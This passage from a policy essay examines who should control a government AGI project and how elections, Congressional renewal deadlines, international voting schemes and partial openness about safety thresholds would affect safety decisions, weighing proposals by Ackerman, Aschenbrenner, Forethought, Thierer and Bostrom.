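Now suppose re-election is worth 100 units to the president, and news that China had taken the lead would lower the chance of it by 60 percentage points. The president would then lose 110 units instead of 50 if China took the lead, so the expected loss from the month of testing would be 3.3 units. If any accident would happen after the election, the benefit of testing would still be 2 units, and the president would skip the tests.

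Voters who feared accidents more could cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the project has already tested for that month, and another month would lower the chance of an accident by only 1 point while again raising the chance of losing the lead by 3. For the public, the expected benefit of waiting is 1 and the expected harm is 1.5, so the project should go ahead without the extra month. But if voters would punish an accident before the election and ignore the loss of the lead, the benefit to the president rises to 1.6, and the president would delay.

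Which mistake is more likely depends largely on timing. News that a rival is ahead could arrive at any moment, while an accident might happen years later, or officials might keep it secret. In a close race with a rival shortly before an election, electoral pressure would therefore probably favor speed, though a public accident could quickly reverse it.

### Where advocates would put control

People who disagree about government control of AGI often disagree about what elections can do. By June 2026, support for taking over AI companies had grown enough that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" their companies, according to Fortune (2026).

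In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and wants the owners to receive no compensation. He bases much of his case on the industry's own warnings, citing an Anthropic researcher who thinks AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. If that is even roughly right, a few owners are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it and cannot remove those owners. Customers can switch to another company, but that won't protect them from an accident at the first one. Senator Sanders' office likewise objects, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that billionaires have developed AI with "virtually no democratic input".

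This argument is a strong criticism of private control, but it assumes that voters could control the officials who replaced the owners, and Ackerman's route to nationalization could make that harder. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he proposes using the Defense Production Act when AI companies need a bailout. He recognizes that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, and that Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse the next year, but he suggests creative legal arguments and, if necessary, adding justices to the Court. A president who got past Congress and the courts this way would weaken institutions that voters would later need to restrain the project, and would pass the same powers to the next president, whatever that president's politics.

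*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) takes the more limited position that the government should turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. This would avoid seizing successful businesses, but voters would still depend on the officials who oversaw the laboratories.

Aschenbrenner wants government control because he thinks neither company boards nor ordinary regulation could handle an intelligence explosion. Leaders might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months when safety results are ambiguous and a report says China has stolen the model. He compares this to fighting a war. Democracies already entrust nuclear weapons to a government chain of command, and he argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained that chain of command for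 far longer than any AI company's special rules have lasted.

Aschenbrenner assumes that elections will produce an acceptable commander and that older institutions will restrain a bad one. But those institutions work partly because leaders need many people to carry out their orders. He points out that a company chief might not need employees' cooperation to seize power, because AI would have automated most of their jobs. The same could be true of a president with a government project. His case for public command is therefore much stronger if Congress decides who can instruct the system before it replaces the people who carry out a president's orders. He claims only that private companies would probably do worse than a government project, not that the government project would be competent.

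Forethought, a research group, prefers not to rely on any one country's elections. If the first AGI project became powerful enough to act as a world government, Forethought would want several democracies to control it, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It is wary of including every country, partly because 64 percent of people surveyed across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, only 31 percent agreed.

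Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests nine founding members. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. For major decisions, such as setting the system's specification or releasing a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders. Leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers.

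If each founder holds a national election about every four years, on dates independent of the others, there is about an 85 percent chance that at least one will hold an election in any nine-month period. A fast project would therefore be much less likely to fit between elections. But a new Canadian government could change only Canada's position, and Canada would hold a small share of the votes. If any founder could use the switches alone, Canada would have far more power. A new government in New Zealand could then stop a training run in Texas, and American leaders might not accept that.

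Members would have to replace Forethought's proposed agreement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years is long enough for most of the founding members to hold an election. It could also be long enough for whoever controlled the AGI to make a new agreement impossible, so the limits on its use would have to work before the deadline. Forethought calls these proposals tentative and recognizes that an international project could be slower and more bureaucratic than a national one.

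Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both government ownership and public shares in AI companies. He fears that companies would compete for political favors and that officials would use their influence to control what AI systems tell people. He cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He would rather rely on competition, broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

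Thierer assumes that elections give officials bad incentives when they run a business. The steel plant fits this assumption well, since workers can see who saved their jobs, while the cost is spread among people who may never notice it. An elected government might keep an AI project going because it employed people in politically important districts. But elected politicians can also correct such mistakes. Thierer praises President Carter and Congress for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected airlines from competition. Competition also gives people little protection against an AI accident at a company they have never dealt with.

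Bostrom wants companies to develop AGI under government regulation, with investors around the world able to buy shares. He doubts that a national project would necessarily stay under democratic control, and such a project would leave out the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. Companies and governments could restrain each other. Voters could elect the officials who regulate the companies, and citizens who owned shares could also vote as investors.

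Bostrom estimates that influence would be slightly less unequal than in an American project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Control by American citizens alone would give a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96, even if they all had equal influence. The coefficient for global stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

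These figures don't account for different voting rights. One of Bostrom's illustrative designs gives ordinary shares one vote each and special shares 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of all shares as special shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. A poor American who owned no shares would have no vote in the company, but would have the same vote for president as its founder.

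Bostrom's plan would also deliberately restrict future voters. He wants governments to promise not to nationalize the companies or impose special punitive taxes, and he wants laws, treaties and data centers abroad to make those promises hard to break. This could protect the companies from a president who wanted to misuse their technology, but it would also make it harder for voters to take control if the companies proved reckless.

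### The same project, classified and partly open

Any of these owners could keep the project secret or let voters see some of it. Two versions of the same American project could have the same staff, computers and foreign rivals but differ in secrecy. In the classified version, a few officials control the project and hide even its existence. In the partly open version, the government publishes a list of the capabilities that would require a halt and announces when a model reaches one of them. Congress must renew the project's mandate by March 31, 2029, ten weeks after the next president takes office, and opposition leaders receive regular classified briefings.

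| Decision | Classified version | Partly open version | Cost to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and funding | Officials hide the money in other budgets | Congress debates it and must vote again in 2029 | Rivals know when it might lose support |
| Pace | The president decides | The opposition can demand delays before renewal | A political dispute may slow the project |
| Safety evidence required | Specialists or their superiors decide | Public thresholds require a halt | Rivals learn which capabilities matter |
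| Whose instructions the system obeys | A few insiders know | Opposition leaders can see the specification | More people can leak it |
| Military and police use | Officials choose in secret | Congress can restrict uses when it renews the mandate | Rivals learn about some limits |
| Disclosing accidents | Officials can hide them | Reaching a threshold triggers an announcement | Rivals learn of a halt |

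Voters could discuss how much harm an AI model must risk before regulators can block it, even without knowing how the model works. According to Ackerman, Anthropic has supported a draft bill that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He thinks this threshold allows far too much harm. Voters could agree or disagree with him, but they would need technical training to judge whether a particular model would cause that much harm.

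Briefing opposition leaders would help much more if they could also vote on renewing the project's mandate. With briefings alone, they might be as powerless as Senator Rockefeller was over the NSA's monitoring. If they learned of a problem, they could refuse to renew the mandate when it was about to expire unless the government fixed it, without telling the public exactly what was wrong. They would still need enough votes, and their colleagues would have to trust a warning they couldn't check.

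The renewal date also affects who decides. A deadline in December 2028 would leave the decision to the outgoing Congress and president, while one in March 2029 would give it to the winners of the election. But if the project could make its irreversible choices in 2027, Congress would need to authorize it for only a few months. Members would then have to vote again before the next election, but voters could not yet replace them.

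The choice of site would change less than other decisions, because large data centers are hard to hide in either version. Voters would know who headed the partly open project, but few would choose a president for that reason. The briefings could matter most for the transfer of power. If opposition leaders could inspect records of how officials used the system, they would be more likely to find out before the election whether the incumbent was using it against them.

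The earlier example gave a classified decision only a 0.25 percent chance of meeting all five conditions for steering. Suppose a published threshold and a required announcement raise the chance that voters learn of the alarming tests from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose also that a rule naming the person who can restart the run raises the chance that voters blame someone on the ballot from 50 to 80 percent, and that the chance that officials foresee this blame rises from 50 to 90 percent. If the other two chances stay the same, the total rises to 5.8 percent, about 23 times the original chance, but officials would still usually have other reasons for their decision. The largest remaining obstacle in this example is that there is only a 20 percent chance that enough voters would care to switch their votes.

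Openness would also make leaks more likely. If each person has a 1 percent annual chance of leaking, as in the earlier example, briefing eight opposition leaders as well as the dozen specialists would raise the annual chance of a leak from 11 to 18 percent. Officials could limit the damage from a leak by keeping the model's weights and technical methods out of the briefings, since the leaders would mainly need the test results, the specification and records of use.

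Announcing a halt might be the hardest drawback to accept, because China could learn that the American project had stopped and might speed up its own work. The government could reduce this risk by waiting 30 days to announce the halt. But the dozen people in charge of the troubled training run have only two weeks to decide whether to continue, so the public would hear about the halt after the run had resumed.
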